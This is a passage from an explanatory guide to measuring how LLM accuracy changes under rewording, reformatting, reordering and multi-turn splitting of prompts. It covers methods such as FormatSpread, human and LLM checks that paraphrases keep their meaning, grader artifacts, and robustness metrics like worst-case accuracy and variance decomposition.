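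GPT-4-turbo's accuracy across all 220 problems fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. Because the search favored orders that caused failures, this drop reflects the effect of an unfavorable order and probably overstates the effect of a random one. Studies that use a search should report how many variants they tried, since a longer search will usually find a worse result.

### FormatSpread: searching through formats

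Testers can also change a prompt's format while keeping its wording fixed. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built FormatSpread, a tool that finds the best and worst of many equivalent formats without testing each one in full. The models they used are old, but the method works on any model a tester can query.

FormatSpread starts with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every allowed format. In "Passage: … || Answer: …", each field has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text, and a joiner (" || ") connects the fields. The tester supplies the choices for each element. Separators include a colon, a dash, a tab and a new line. Descriptors can be in capitals, lower case or title case. List items can be labelled with numbers, letters or Roman numerals, with wrappers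 such as (A), A. or [A].

Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and, ignoring case, the same descriptors. Further rules exclude odd combinations, such as a new line after "Input:" when the next field follows on the same line. If the labels change from A and B to I and II, every mention of them in the instruction changes too.

Even one small change within this grammar could greatly affect accuracy. In a stereotype classification task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when Sclar and colleagues counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other options. The best format can also depend on how the tester scores the answers. When they instead checked whether the model's output began with the right answer, accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them.

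Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. FormatSpread needs far fewer, because it uses Thompson sampling, a method for spending most of a budget on the options that still look promising. For each format it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that represents how likely each possible accuracy is. The curve has two parameters, a and b, and its average is a/(a + b). FormatSpread sets b to 5 at the start and normally chooses a so that the average equals the accuracy of the original format. If the original scores 75%, every format starts at Beta(15, 5). The search then repeats three steps:

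1. Draw one random number from each format's curve.
2. Test the format with the highest number on 20 new questions.
3. Add the number of right answers to that format's a, and the number of wrong answers to its b.

A format that gets 18 of its first 20 questions right moves to Beta(33, 7), with an average of 82.5%. One that gets only 10 right moves to Beta(25, 15), with an average of 62.5%, and is less likely to draw the highest number next time. Because the draws are random, uncertain formats still occasionally get tested, so one unlucky batch doesn't eliminate a good format. When half of the budget is used, FormatSpread keeps all the results and starts testing the format with the lowest number to find the worst one.

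With 51,200 runs, the spread between the two formats the search found was within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the same runs equally among the formats gave an error of about 4 points, because each format then gets only 160 questions and can easily score highest by luck.

For GPT-3.5, Sclar and colleagues used 40,000 runs per task, which cost less than $10 on average. The median spread across 53 tasks was 6.4 points, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 14.8, and the largest was 56.2. Some of this spread probably comes from the scoring, because they counted an answer only if the output began with it, so a right answer in an unexpected form scored zero.

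The spread also depends on how many formats the tester tries. In tests with an open model, trying 20 formats instead of 10 would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. A reported spread therefore means little unless the tester says how many formats they used.

Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one model did worse with the first of two formats, a second model also did worse with it only 56% to 61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Comparing models on a test set built from one model's worst formats would therefore be unfair to that model.

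### Reordering options, premises and data

When answer options are reordered, the answer key has to be updated, and an option like "Both A and B" no longer means the same thing once A and B have moved. Kodavali and Singh also edited the options. Replacing a wrong option with "None of these" keeps the correct answer the same, but replacing the correct option requires the model to reject everything else on the list. That is a different task, so a drop in accuracy wouldn't show that the model is sensitive to layout.

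A reordering also changes several things at once, and controlled shuffles can separate their effects. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) used questions with 20 options, only three of which were serious candidates for the model. Shuffling all 20 options changed 17.8% of the answers from Qwen3-8B and 11.0% of those from Gemma 4 12B. Shuffling only the three candidates among their own positions changed 14.0% and 7.2%, respectively.

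The models still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of their answers when the three candidates stayed in place and only the other 17 options moved, so a preference for certain letters or positions does not fully explain the changes. A tester who moves only the correct option through positions A, B, C and so on would miss part of the effect.

Chen and colleagues also ran a cleaner experiment than R-GSM on the order of premises, the facts and rules from which a model has to draw a conclusion. Without searching for failures, they generated logic problems from rules about invented words, such as "If rabe, then thoxe", and arranged the rules in five kinds of order. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules followed the order of the proof, and between 76.0% and 84.5% of the time in the other four orders.

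Later results on the effect of statement order are mixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) still finds significant effects in reasoning models, although shuffling helped on one type of problem because it broke up misleading groups of related statements. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found almost no effect. They described a line of up to 1,024 people with statements like "Amy is in front of Bob", then asked about the two people at the ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Fully rewriting them, for example as "Bob is behind Amy", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

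The person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement alone answers the question. A model can therefore succeed without following the chain, whereas the earlier proofs required every step. Success on this question doesn't show that premise order has stopped mattering.

Extra reasoning removed most of the sensitivity to rewriting for lines of up to 1,024 people, where GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort scored at least 99.4% on both versions. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it got 94.0% of the original problems right but 65.0% of the rewritten ones. That test also changed how the problems were presented, so length may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

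Documents and data records need the same care as premises. If the subscription company retrieves three policy pages for its agent, it can test them in all six orders, unless one page says "the rule above" or the order shows which policy is newest. In an account record, it can move the "plan" field below the "email" field, or rename "end_date" to "expires_on". Renaming "end_date" to "date" would not be a fair test, because the agent could no longer tell which date it was.

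Testers can also reword a tool's description without changing its meaning, for example from "Closes a customer's subscription" to "Ends a customer's plan." If they rename the tool itself, the test software has to translate the new name back to the original before it runs the command. Otherwise the agent will appear to fail even when it has chosen the right tool.

### Splitting one request over several turns

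Customers often spread a request over several messages. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting benchmark instructions into shards, each with one piece of information. In one math problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long it will take him to have 60. The first shard contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later shards add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

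The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the model received the original instruction. In the second, it received all the shards, which are reworded pieces of that instruction, at once in a bulleted list. In the third, a second language model played the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. The bulleted list is an important control because sharding rewords the instruction as well as dividing it. If the model also did badly on the list, the cause could be the rewording or some lost information.

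Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on 600 instructions from six tasks, including coding, database queries and summaries, and repeated each conversation 10 times. The models kept 95.1% of their original performance on the bulleted list, but lost an average of 39% when the shards arrived one at a time. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting the instruction into two messages was enough to lower performance.

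The split version becomes equivalent to the original only when the last message arrives. Before then, the request is underspecified, and a good assistant would ask a question or wait. Once the model has all the information, it should get the answer right. The scoring also favored the split version, because the conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so it could have several attempts, while the original condition allowed one.

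The simulated user was less helpful than many real ones because it revealed at most one fact per message, even if the model asked for everything at once. The 39% figure therefore better reflects how models handle information that arrives slowly than how often they fail real customers.

Newer models still score lower when a request is split. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports drops of at least 31% for models that had no special training for split requests. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same six kinds of task and scored them from 0 to 1. The loss varied by model and task, and models that scored higher with the full instruction didn't necessarily lose less when it was split.

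They also replayed nearly 3,000 of the conversations after replacing each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". This raised the final score by only 0.027 on average, so the earlier replies seem to explain a small part of the loss. The effect was concentrated in certain conversations. Among 237 that had gone badly, changing a single reply improved the result in 63.7%. But they tried about six replies in each conversation, so some of these improvements may be due to luck.

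If a system looks up documents before it answers, splitting the request across turns can also change which documents it finds. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting lowered performance both with and without retrieval, by an amount that differed between retrieval methods. A tester should record what the system retrieved at each turn to avoid mistaking a failure to find the right page for a failure to follow the conversation.

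### Building a test set for the subscription company

A company can change both the wording and the layout of a test message, such as a cancellation message, as long as it applies the changes in a sensible order. It should add typos last, because a model that rewords a misspelled message will probably correct the typos.

| Variant | Operations | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 17-0 | None | "Please cancel my subscription. I moved abroad last week. The account is under my work email." |
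| 17-1 | Model rewording | "I'd like to cancel my subscription because I moved abroad last week. It's registered under my work email." |
| 17-2 | Human rewording, then two typos | "cancel my sub pls, moved abraod last week, its on my wrok email" |
| 17-3 | Conversion to a form, then new field names | "Type: cancel / Why: moved abroad last week / Login: work email" |

Variants 17-1 and 17-3 state that the move abroad is the reason for cancelling, which the customer only implied. This change is harmless if the company accepts cancellations for any reason, but not if it waives a fee for people who move. The company could also split the message into three, starting with "Please cancel my subscription." If the customer has two accounts, an agent that acts on the first message may close the wrong one before the second message arrives.

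The company then has to decide how many variants of each kind to include. In the invented input mix from the previous section, 70% of messages were clean, 20% had typos and 10% contained a pasted form. If the company makes ten variants of each item, seven could be clean rewordings, two could have typos and one could contain a pasted form. For 200 items, that gives 1,400 clean messages, 400 with typos and 200 with forms. The system's overall failure rate on this set should be close to its rate in use, which was 2.1% in the earlier example.

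Only 200 of those messages are forms, but forms cause nearly half of the failures. The company could learn more about forms by testing equal numbers of each kind, but it would then have to weight the three failure rates by 70%, 20% and 10%. A plain average of the rates assumed earlier (1%, 2% and 10%) would give 4.3%, about twice the rate customers would experience.

Matching the shares may not be enough if customers who use different formats also make different requests. If most pasted forms come from businesses cancelling fifty accounts at once, turning item 17 into a form won't reproduce the difficulty of those requests. The company would need to write some new test items for bulk cancellations and turn those into forms.

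## Checking that the meaning is unchanged and the grading is fair

The subscription company now has 2,000 test messages, made from 200 items with ten variants each. Suppose its system handles the original version of one message correctly but fails on a reworded version. The system may be sensitive to wording, the rewording may have changed the request, or the grader may have marked a correct reply as wrong because it came in an unexpected form. In the last two cases the fault is in the test, and the company could waste months trying to fix a system that works.

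### Asking people whether two versions match

The most direct check is to show people both versions and ask whether they mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues asked five annotators whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a study of paraphrased factual questions, used a stricter instruction. At least three graduate students looked at each pair and had to reject any paraphrase that added, removed or changed an important entity, relation or condition.

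The stricter instruction would probably catch variant 17-1 of the cancellation message, which turned the move abroad into a stated reason for cancelling. Someone who checks only whether both messages ask for the same thing could easily miss this change.

Faghih and colleagues' annotators agreed with their automatic checks on 98.0% of pairs from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Even low error rates add up when each item has many variants. The math problems had about eight paraphrases each, so if 7.6% of the paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one faulty paraphrase (1 − 0.924⁸ ≈ 0.47). That could badly distort worst-case accuracy, the share of items a model gets right under every variant, although many faults are too small to change the answer.

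*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) gives similar agreement rates for 1,072 pairs. But its pair counts for each benchmark and two of its three rates are identical to those of Faghih and colleagues. Both papers probably use the same annotations, so this one adds little independent support.

People also disagree with each other, especially about synonyms. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had two annotators judge 4,452 paraphrases of short scenes, with a third to break ties. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the paraphrases, which counted as valid if they followed the instruction, kept the meaning and sounded natural.

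About 90% of the formal rewrites passed, but only 77% of GPT-4o's synonym versions and 62% of DeepSeek's did. In one of DeepSeek's failures, a family that "needed a new roommate" instead needed "a novel lodger", and two "interested" friends became "fascinated". Changes of meaning made up 41% of GPT-4o's synonym errors and 53% of DeepSeek's, or roughly 9.5% and 20% of all their synonym versions. Most of the other errors were unnatural wording.

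Agreement between the two annotators was at least 0.75 on formal rewrites but only 0.16 to 0.23 on synonyms, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They mostly disagreed about what sounded natural, but sometimes also about meaning, as when one accepted a change from "missed a lot of work" to "avoided a lot of work". A company that relies on a single reader will miss some of these changes in meaning.

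### Similarity scores

Testers can feasibly read 2,000 messages but not 200,000, so they automate the check. The method that needs the least computation uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester computes a similarity score, with a maximum of 1, for each original and its paraphrase, and discards paraphrases that score below a cut-off.

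A high similarity score doesn't guarantee that two texts mean the same thing. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes a calibration test in which statements and their negations scored above 0.95, as did true paraphrases. "Please cancel my subscription" and "Please don't cancel my subscription" could therefore pass as equivalent. The study's remedy was to add fixed rules that compare the negations and numbers in the two texts.

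A low score doesn't guarantee a different meaning either. With a cut-off of 0.75, Chataigner and colleagues lost a valid formal rewrite that changed "soared" to "demonstrated proficiency" in describing a job candidate's interview. The same cut-off let through a change from "interviewing an engineering candidate" to "discussing with an engineering hopeful", which the annotators had rejected. Even when the researchers combined the cut-off with other automatic filters, the annotators had judged a third of the synonym versions that passed to be invalid.

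One of those other filters was meant to remove unnatural wording by rejecting any paraphrase that a small language model scored as much less predictable than the original. Adding this filter made the filtering less accurate for paraphrases in African American English, perhaps because the small model was biased against features of the dialect.

Cut-offs can discard the most informative paraphrases. A message like "cancel my sub pls, moved abroad, its on my work email" might expose a weakness, but it shares few words with the original, and a model trained on edited text would rate it as unusual. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows that raising a paraphrase filter's threshold admits fewer false paraphrases but rejects more valid ones. It favors strictness because its filter selects training data, where a bad example does more harm than a missing one. Strictness is more harmful in a test, because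 a system can look robust if the filter has removed everything unusual.

### Language models as judges of meaning

An LLM judge reads both versions and decides whether they are equivalent. Faghih and colleagues combined this with two other checks. They first discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, since these hardly test anything. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same. Finally, a smaller model checked whether each text entailed the other, meaning that neither could be true without the other. Checking only one direction could miss a dropped refund request, because "cancel my subscription and refund last month" entails "cancel my subscription", but not the reverse.

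Faghih and colleagues then repeated the math test with a second judge, GPT-5, and kept only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Agreement with people rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. For Llama-3-8B, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings on 13.1% of problems, down only slightly from 13.7%. They conclude that bad paraphrases do not explain the instability.

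That is convincing for the weaker models but less so for the stronger ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. Each change is only about a dozen problems, so the estimates are rough, but bad paraphrases may have caused a third or more of these two models' apparent instability. One percentage point of error in the test matters much more for a model that is unstable on 3% of problems than for one that is unstable on 13%, so testers have to check the variants more carefully for better systems.

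LLM judges are also worse at finding bad items than their overall agreement with people suggests. The best evidence comes from a related task in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, 2026), which uses pairs of sentences where one is supposed to be acceptable English and the other is not. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For 19 of the pairs, no more than half of the people chose the intended sentence. In one of these, "James is pleasant to flee from" was supposed to be acceptable and "James is apt to flee from" was not.

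Three language models judged the same pairs. They agreed with the majority of people on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But bad pairs were so rare that a judge that approved every pair would have agreed about 94.5% of the time. The models caught only 9% to 20% of the bad pairs, while a single person caught 47%. This result rests on only 19 bad pairs. In a French set with 112 bad pairs, the gap was smaller, with the models catching 38% to 46% and one person catching 50%.

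The valid items that the judge models rejected tended to be harder ones. Tang and Qu tested ten small open models, whose accuracy was 18.9 points lower on the valid pairs that an LLM judge had flagged than on those it had accepted. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the tested models' scores by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random. Tang and Qu found the same pattern in Dutch, though the increase was only 1.6 points.

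Nobody has shown that this happens with paraphrases, but the likely cause would apply to them too. Models learn from similar text, so the same wordings may be unfamiliar to them. A company that deletes every paraphrase its judge model rejects could end up with a test that is too easy. Tang and Qu recommend sending flagged items to people, who can keep the good ones.

A developer may justify an LLM judge with the alternative annotator test, which *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) explains. The test compares the model with each human annotator in turn to see which is closer to the remaining annotators. The model passes if it beats more than half of the annotators. But a judge can pass by doing well on ordinary pairs and still miss most of the rare bad ones.

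A simple remedy is to plant known failures, such as variants that say "pause" instead of "cancel", and count how many the judge catches. Romanou and colleagues' judge found only 5 failures in 2,400 variants. A result like that is much more reassuring if the judge has caught nearly all of the planted failures.

### Confirming that the answer still holds

Two questions can look equivalent to a general reader and still have different answers. For technical material, someone with the right expertise should work out the answer to the changed version.

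*OKBench* (2025) checked questions based on news articles in three steps. Annotators guessed the answers, then read the article and answered again, and finally saw the official answers and judged whether the article supported them. For *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a set of questions with several correct options, experienced annotators reviewed the answers to 1,650 questions that had passed an earlier check. They discarded 47 because of ambiguity or disagreement and 46 for poor quality, about 6% in total.

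Both projects checked original questions, but the same steps would work for variants. The expert should answer before seeing the original wording or the official answer, because someone who already knows that the answer is "Hierarchy of needs" will easily recognize it in a damaged version, while a newcomer may not. In the cancellation example, the expert would be an experienced clerk who reads only the variant and writes down which account to close and on what date.

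### Did the synonyms spoil the questions?

Models lost an average of 7.72 points of accuracy on MMLU in Kostić and colleagues' synonym test, but they report no human check of the variants. Without such a check, even a large drop in accuracy is hard to interpret.

Their own example suggests this was a mistake. In the Maslow question, the rewriting model damaged the incorrect options as well as the correct one, changing "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit" and "Goal-setting" to "Objective-establishing". A psychology student would have to translate the whole list back into the original terms.

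The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss such damage could explain. (This is our calculation, not one that Kostić and colleagues made.) Suppose a share q of the questions become unanswerable, and models guess on those with a 25% chance of being right. A model with original accuracy a would then score (1 − q)a + 0.25q, so its loss would be

q(a − 0.25)

Setting q to 0.16 gives a good fit for the strongest models:

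| Model | Original accuracy | Predicted loss (points) | Observed loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 69.6% | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 6.6 | 9.7 |
| Gemma-3-1b | 38.8% | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The prediction was within one point for 13 of the 23 models. The other ten did worse than predicted, and nine of them originally scored between 58% and 77%. Perhaps some questions became harder but not impossible, and the strongest models could still answer them.

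A value of 16% is plausible, since it lies between the rates of 9.5% and 20% at which synonym versions changed the meaning in Chataigner and colleagues' study. But that study used different models and simpler text, and a change of meaning doesn't always make a question unanswerable.

The calculation also offers a simpler explanation for why larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU in Kostić and colleagues' study (the correlation was 0.84). A small model that was already close to guessing has little accuracy to lose. Kostić and colleagues instead interpret the pattern as a sign that larger models are less robust on this task. Spoiled questions would also lower every model's score in a predictable way and leave the ranking almost unchanged, as happened in their results.

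The main rival explanation is that models have memorized the original wording. MMLU has been public since 2020, and *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that a scan for leaked text flagged 13.8% of 513 sampled questions. Six models also lost an average of 7.0 points on 100 questions when they were reworded to refer to things indirectly. The losses were largest in law and ethics, which also had high rates of leaked questions. But indirect references could also make the questions harder for people, so this experiment has the same weakness. Memorization would also explain why larger models lose more, since they can memorize more.

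Rewording the question but not the answer options helps to separate the two explanations. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) did this with 34 models and six benchmarks. On MMLU, 28 of the models did worse on the reworded questions, so damaged options cannot fully explain the drops. More models tended to do worse on older benchmarks, which would fit memorization, but with only six benchmarks the trend was not statistically significant.

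Lunardi and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases still need manual checks. For now, they take it as a good sign that models gave more distinct answers as they added paraphrases. But adding paraphrases can never reduce the number of distinct answers, and bad paraphrases would also increase it.

The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on whether the options are changed too. Gemma-3-12B lost 8.7 points in Kostić and colleagues' synonym test, which changed both the questions and the options. The same model lost only 2.3 points in Chataigner and colleagues' test on eight MMLU subjects, where other models freely reworded the questions alone. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different questions and prompts. But if models relied mainly on memorized questions, rewording the questions should have lowered the score by more than 2.3 points.

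Real sensitivity to wording must also play some part. Faghih and colleagues found that models often failed on a question's original wording but answered a paraphrase correctly. Neither memorized wording nor spoiled paraphrases would explain that.

The evidence suggests that spoiled questions caused much of the 7.72-point loss, but does not show exactly how much. To help estimate this, one group of experts could answer the original questions and another group the changed ones. If the wording is merely unfamiliar to the models, both groups should do about equally well. If 16% of the changed questions are spoiled and the first group scores 90%, the second should score only about 80%. About 300 answers from each group would be enough to detect that gap.

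### When the grader causes the variation

Even when every variant preserves the original meaning, a rigid grader can make a model look unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared rigid scoring with scoring by an LLM judge that was given the correct answer.

For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the options, without looking at a written answer. This works if the prompt leads straight to a letter, but one of the templates told the model to reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that follows this instruction should give most of the probability for the next word to "I", so the relative probabilities of the options at that point may mean little. For questions about stories, the rigid method counted shared words, so "Fifty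 years" got only half marks when the official answer was "50 years".

The choice of grader strongly affected how much scores varied between templates. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the LLM judge, the standard deviation was 0.005, or half a percentage point. Llama-2's standard deviation fell from 0.14 to 0.02, and it is a much older model, so the stability isn't just a recent improvement in models. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

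Fair grading doesn't require a language model. Hua and colleagues graded a set of competition math problems with software that simplified expressions and recognized equivalent ones, and the results were about as stable as with the LLM judge. The judge was less dependable on free text. Its agreement with people was 0.92 overall but only 0.67 for questions about stories, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

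Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of grading, but their own human grading only partly supports this. They took 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark every answer. Only 73% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates, with 86% for ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average accuracy had barely changed, and 52% for GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science test. The students rarely disagreed about the GPQA answers, so grading errors can't explain much of that variation.

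Requiring twelve identical verdicts is a demanding standard, because one different verdict is enough to fail it. Hua and colleagues also report an overall agreement of 0.81 between templates, which implies that two randomly chosen templates would give different verdicts on at most about 9% of questions. That is far less variation than rigid scoring suggests, but a company handling thousands of requests a day would still notice it.

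A few precautions make an LLM judge fairer. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two judges that did not know which model had written a response, a third to settle disagreements, and people or a stronger model for the remaining cases. Faghih and colleagues used four judges and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both of the stronger ones. Testers who use such a rule should report how many answers it leaves unlabelled, since these difficult cases may be the ones where the wording made a difference.

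The judge should also grade every answer using the same version of the question. This can be the original, because the correct answer is the same for all the variants. If the prompt included each variant's typos and slang, the judge's own sensitivity to wording could affect the verdict.

### When a wrong format is a real failure

An LLM judge can also be too lenient. Suppose the subscription company's agent has to send its decision to the billing software in a fixed format, with one field for the action and another for the account number. The software can't act on anything else.

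| Agent's output | Verdict if a person reads it | Verdict if the billing software reads it |
|---|---|---|
| action: cancel; account: 4417 | Correct | Correct |
| "Sure, I'll cancel account 4417." | Correct | Failure, because nothing happens |
| action: cancel; account: 4471 | Wrong account | Wrong account, and the software closes it |

If the agent produces the first output for a formal message but the second for a casual one, the customer who wrote casually keeps paying for a subscription they asked to cancel. A judge that looks only at meaning would mark both outputs correct and miss the problem. But if a person will read the reply, or if the prompt never specified a format, a judge should not mark the second output wrong.

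The fairest approach is to grade the output with the same software that will receive it in deployment, and to record separately whether the decision was right and whether the software could read the output, because the two failures need different repairs. A wrong decision means the agent misunderstood the customer, but the company may be able to fix unreadable output by restricting the agent to the permitted fields.

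The grading should also account for retries. Tang and Qu needed their judges to return a list in a fixed format, and they repeated a request up to five times if the reply didn't fit. They eventually got a usable reply to every request, although one batch kept coming back empty until they split it in half. If the company's system will retry in the same way, the test should allow the same number of attempts and record how many each request took, because a customer may give up before the fifth.

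## How robustness is measured

After the subscription company grades its test messages, it has a grid of results with a row for each item, a column for each wording, and a 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) in each cell. The company can turn this grid into a score in several ways, and the same system can look perfectly robust on one score and unreliable on another.

Suppose the company tests 100 items in five wordings, and three systems each get 450 of the 500 answers right. System A fails the same 10 items in every wording. System B also fails 10 items in each wording, but a different 10 each time. System C gets everything right in four wordings and fails 50 items in the fifth.

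| Measure | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Spread | 0 points | 0 points | 50 points |
| Worst-case accuracy | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Pairwise agreement | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Variance within items (total 0.09) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

### Averages, extremes and agreement

Average accuracy is the share of all results that are correct. If customers use the five wordings equally often, each system will fail 10% of the time. But a customer whose request fails in System B can reword it and succeed, while no rewording will help in System A.

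Spread is the accuracy of the best wording minus the accuracy of the worst. It identifies System C's problem, but one faulty column can determine the result. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested small models on several versions of each prompt, one of which asked the model to reason before answering. The grader read only the first character of each reply, so accuracy on a science test appeared to drop by 72% to 88%. Searching the same replies for a final answer recovered 94% of the loss on average. The paper excludes the reasoning version from its spread calculation.

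Chance also contributes to the spread. If a system failed each item at random 10% of the time, regardless of wording, the gap between its highest and lowest scores on five wordings of a 100-item test would typically be about 7 points.

Worst-case accuracy is the share of items that a system gets right in every wording tested. It is 50% for System B, which fails in at least one wording on half of the items. Spread doesn't reflect these failures because it compares the average accuracy of each wording, and the failures cancel out in the averages. Faghih and colleagues also measure the share of items that a model gets right in at least one wording, which is 90% for System A and 100% for System B. They call the difference between the two shares the reliability gap, which is zero for System A and 50 points for System B.

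Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen wordings of an item give the same result. If an item is right in c of k wordings, the share of pairs that disagree is

2c(k − c) / (k(k − 1))

If a system answers an item correctly in four of five wordings, its disagreement on that item is 8/20, or 40%. Half of System B's items are like this, so its overall disagreement is 20%.

A company can also compare the answers themselves, which may give a different result because two wrong answers can differ. Faghih and colleagues scored answers to math problems both ways and found that some models were fairly consistent in whether they were right but gave varying numbers when they were wrong.

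The choice of measure can double the apparent instability of the same model on the same questions. The earlier figure of 13.9% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA counts only the questions where the original wording's result differed from the most common result across wordings. Counting every question where at least two wordings gave different results raises the figure to 29.7%.

For agents, Rabanser and colleagues use an accuracy ratio:

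R = min(Acc_para / Acc₀, 1)

Acc₀ is accuracy on the original instructions and Acc_para is accuracy on paraphrases of them. The ratio makes it easier to compare systems with different accuracy, but it can't detect failures that move from one item to another, so Systems A and B both score 1. For System C, the table assumes that the original is one of the four good wordings. The four paraphrases then average 87.5%, which gives a ratio of 0.875. If the original were the bad wording, the paraphrases would score 100% against its 50%, and the cap would reduce the ratio from 2 to 1, making System C appear perfectly robust.

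The ratio also makes changes look small when accuracy is high. A drop from 99% to 98% gives a ratio of 0.99, although the number of failures has doubled.

### Splitting the variance

Another approach is to ask how much of the variation in results comes from some items being harder than others, and how much comes from the same item giving different results. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

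Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | item]) + E[Var(Y | item)]

The total variance in scores is the sum of two terms. The first is the variance of the items' average scores, which reflects their difficulty. The second is the average variance within an item, which reflects sensitivity to the variants. When accuracy is 90%, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

In System A, 90 items average 1 and 10 items average 0. The variance of those averages is 0.09, which is the first term. Nothing varies within an item, so the second term is 0. In System B, 50 items average 1 and the other 50 average 0.8. Each average is 0.1 away from the overall mean of 0.9, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within an item is 0 for the first 50 items and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for the rest, so the second term is the average of the two, 0.08.

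Romanou and colleagues define the brittleness score as the second term's share of the total. It is zero for System A and 89% for System B. Because the score is a share, it can be high even for an excellent system. A system that gets only one of the 500 results wrong has a brittleness score of about 80%, because nearly all of its tiny variance comes from that one item. A company should therefore look at the amount of variance as well as the share.

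The split also can't distinguish System B from System C, because in both, half of the items fail in exactly one wording. The company would have to check the accuracy for each wording to see that System C has one bad wording it could avoid, while System B does not.

*RoParQ* (2025), a study of paraphrased multiple-choice questions, uses a similar measure, the standard deviation of accuracy across a question's three variants. If a tester calculated this for each item and averaged the results, System A would get 0 and System B would get 0.2. If the tester instead calculated the accuracy of each wording across all items and then took the standard deviation of those five scores, both systems would get 0.

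These calculations are only useful if the variants all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires them to have the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. This requirement would exclude Karmakar and Chatterjee's version that asked for reasoning. The study also notes that averaging over more items, wordings and runs reduces the error from each of those sources, but can't correct an error that the grader makes every time.

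### Separating wording from chance

System B might not be sensitive to wording at all. Suppose a system always gets 50 items right and has an 80% chance of getting each of the other 50 right, whatever the wording. It would also average 90%, with a variance of 0.08 within items. With only one run of each wording, its results could look much like System B's.

To tell the two apart, it has to run each wording several times. For one of the unstable items, ten runs of each wording might look like this:

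| Cause of the failures | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to wording | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Run-to-run variation | 8/10 | 7/10 | 9/10 | 8/10 | 8/10 |

With repeated runs, the variance has three parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | item]) + E[Var(E[Y | item, wording] | item)] + E[Var(Y | item, wording)]

The middle term is the variation in success rate between wordings of the same item, and the last term is the variation between runs of the same wording. Romanou and colleagues derived this version but ran each variant only once, so they treat their estimate of sensitivity to wording as an upper limit.

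Even with ten runs per wording, success rates will differ a little by chance. For an item with an 80% success rate, the variance between runs is 0.16, which adds about 0.16/10 = 0.016 to the variance between the wordings' success rates. A tester should subtract this amount before attributing the remaining variance to wording.

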